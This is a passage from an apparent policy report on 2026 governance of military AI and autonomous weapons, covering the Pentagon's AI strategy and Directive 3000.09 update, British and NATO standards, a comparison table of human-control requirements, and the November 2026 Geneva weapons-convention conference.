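On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that calls for an "AI-first" fighting force. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that he also told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and Hegseth ordered the department to designate the company a supply chain risk. If suppliers' limits are removed, restrictions on these uses depend more on the government's own rules.

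Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that the January strategy "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgement. This is probably an overstatement, because the requirement is still in Directive 3000.09, and the president treated the directive as still in force when he ordered an update to it five months after the strategy. The strategy may have changed how seriously officials take the requirement, but that is harder to establish.

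The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered the update. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required annual reviews after that. By early December there was no public sign of a new version. The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. It also stresses the chain of command and commanders' accountability. However, its only mention of human oversight by name is in an accusation that America's competitors neglect it, so it gives little indication of whether the new version will keep the words "appropriate levels of human judgment".

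Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the danger of a hasty revision, asking what would offset the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). His office says he also asked how it would prevent autonomous systems from firing on American troops, which is a practical question as well as a moral one after the losses of the Tornado and two F/A-18s.

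The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, says that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI but doesn't supply any. But the doctrine also tells the armed forces to avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human control, according to *Bloomberg*, an article on the Russian site Mail.ru. That amounts to a warning about automation bias, but in Skitka's experiments a warning alone did little to reduce this bias among students.

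In September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply drones and robots for all the services. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October.

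The command still needs a firm legal basis. Vincent writes that creating it requires legislation, while National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create it under existing law and may need Congress only for the special budget and purchasing powers. Neither account suggests that the command would change who approves an attack, but it could affect earlier controls such as testing. A Senate bill would give a very similar command its own authority to conduct operational tests, so an organisation under pressure to deliver drones quickly would also judge whether they were ready. The House had not adopted that provision.

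### Britain, NATO and the Political Declaration

British policy is worded differently but leaves commanders similar discretion. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, quotes the Ministry of Defence as seeking meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement". Under the ministry's 2022 policy, this could mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates. Britain could therefore let a weapon choose its own targets within set limits, without approval for each one, and still comply with its stated policy.

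British ministers have said that the country has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. In 2023 a House of Lords committee pressed them to define the term, because the promise means little without a definition, but the government declined. It can therefore gradually reduce the human role in choosing targets without ever having to announce that its weapons have become fully autonomous.

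The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. One clause says states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand what it can and can't do, so that they judge each use in context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". In Skitka's experiments, training of this kind had only partial success. The declaration isn't binding, and nobody inspects whether states carry it out.

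| Text | Main standard | Legal force | Must a person approve each attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Binding within the Pentagon, which can waive the senior review | No |
| British policy | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | National policy | No |
| NATO principles | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Political commitment | No |
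| Political Declaration | Trained users who understand the system | Political commitment | No |
| Statement by 42 states, September 2025 | "Meaningful human control" | Negotiating position | Depends on the definition |
| Red Cross proposal | Ban some autonomous weapons, restrict the rest | Proposed treaty | Only if the target is a person |

No standard that governments have adopted requires a person to approve every attack. The Red Cross's proposal comes closest, since it would ban autonomous weapons that target people, so a person would have to choose any human target. For attacks on objects such as tanks and missiles, the Red Cross would allow autonomous weapons if their use were limited by type of target, area and duration, and supervised by people who could step in.

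### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol. Their review conference, held every five years, met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November.

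A group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it should be binding. A 2025 draft by the group called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for limits on targets, duration and area, which is close to the idea of control before launch. The experts could agree on this language partly because governments with very different weapons can each claim to meet it.

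In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch joined Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots in asking the conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the others. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

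The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop". Both governments have long argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. The United States has preferred national policies and voluntary commitments, while Russia has held that each state should decide what form human control takes. Existing law does forbid indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, but it doesn't specify how well a commander must be able to predict a weapon's behaviour before using it. A new protocol could set that standard.

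The conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. A News reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding agreement was still possible. She acknowledged that the secretary-general had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a UN committee had called for negotiations the month before. It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrictions on the rest.

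Those 163 states could eventually negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States and Russia never joined the mine treaty and would probably stay out of this one too. The treaty might still create a stigma that affects countries outside it, but the banned weapons would be harder to recognise than mines, because two drones that look identical may differ only in a software setting that makes one wait for an operator's approval. Inspectors would therefore need access to code and records that armed forces guard closely.

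Even a binding protocol might not cover the systems behind some of the errors described earlier, because the experts' mandate is limited to autonomous weapons. By the American account, people made the final decision at Minab, so under a treaty with the same limit, only existing law would have applied to that strike.
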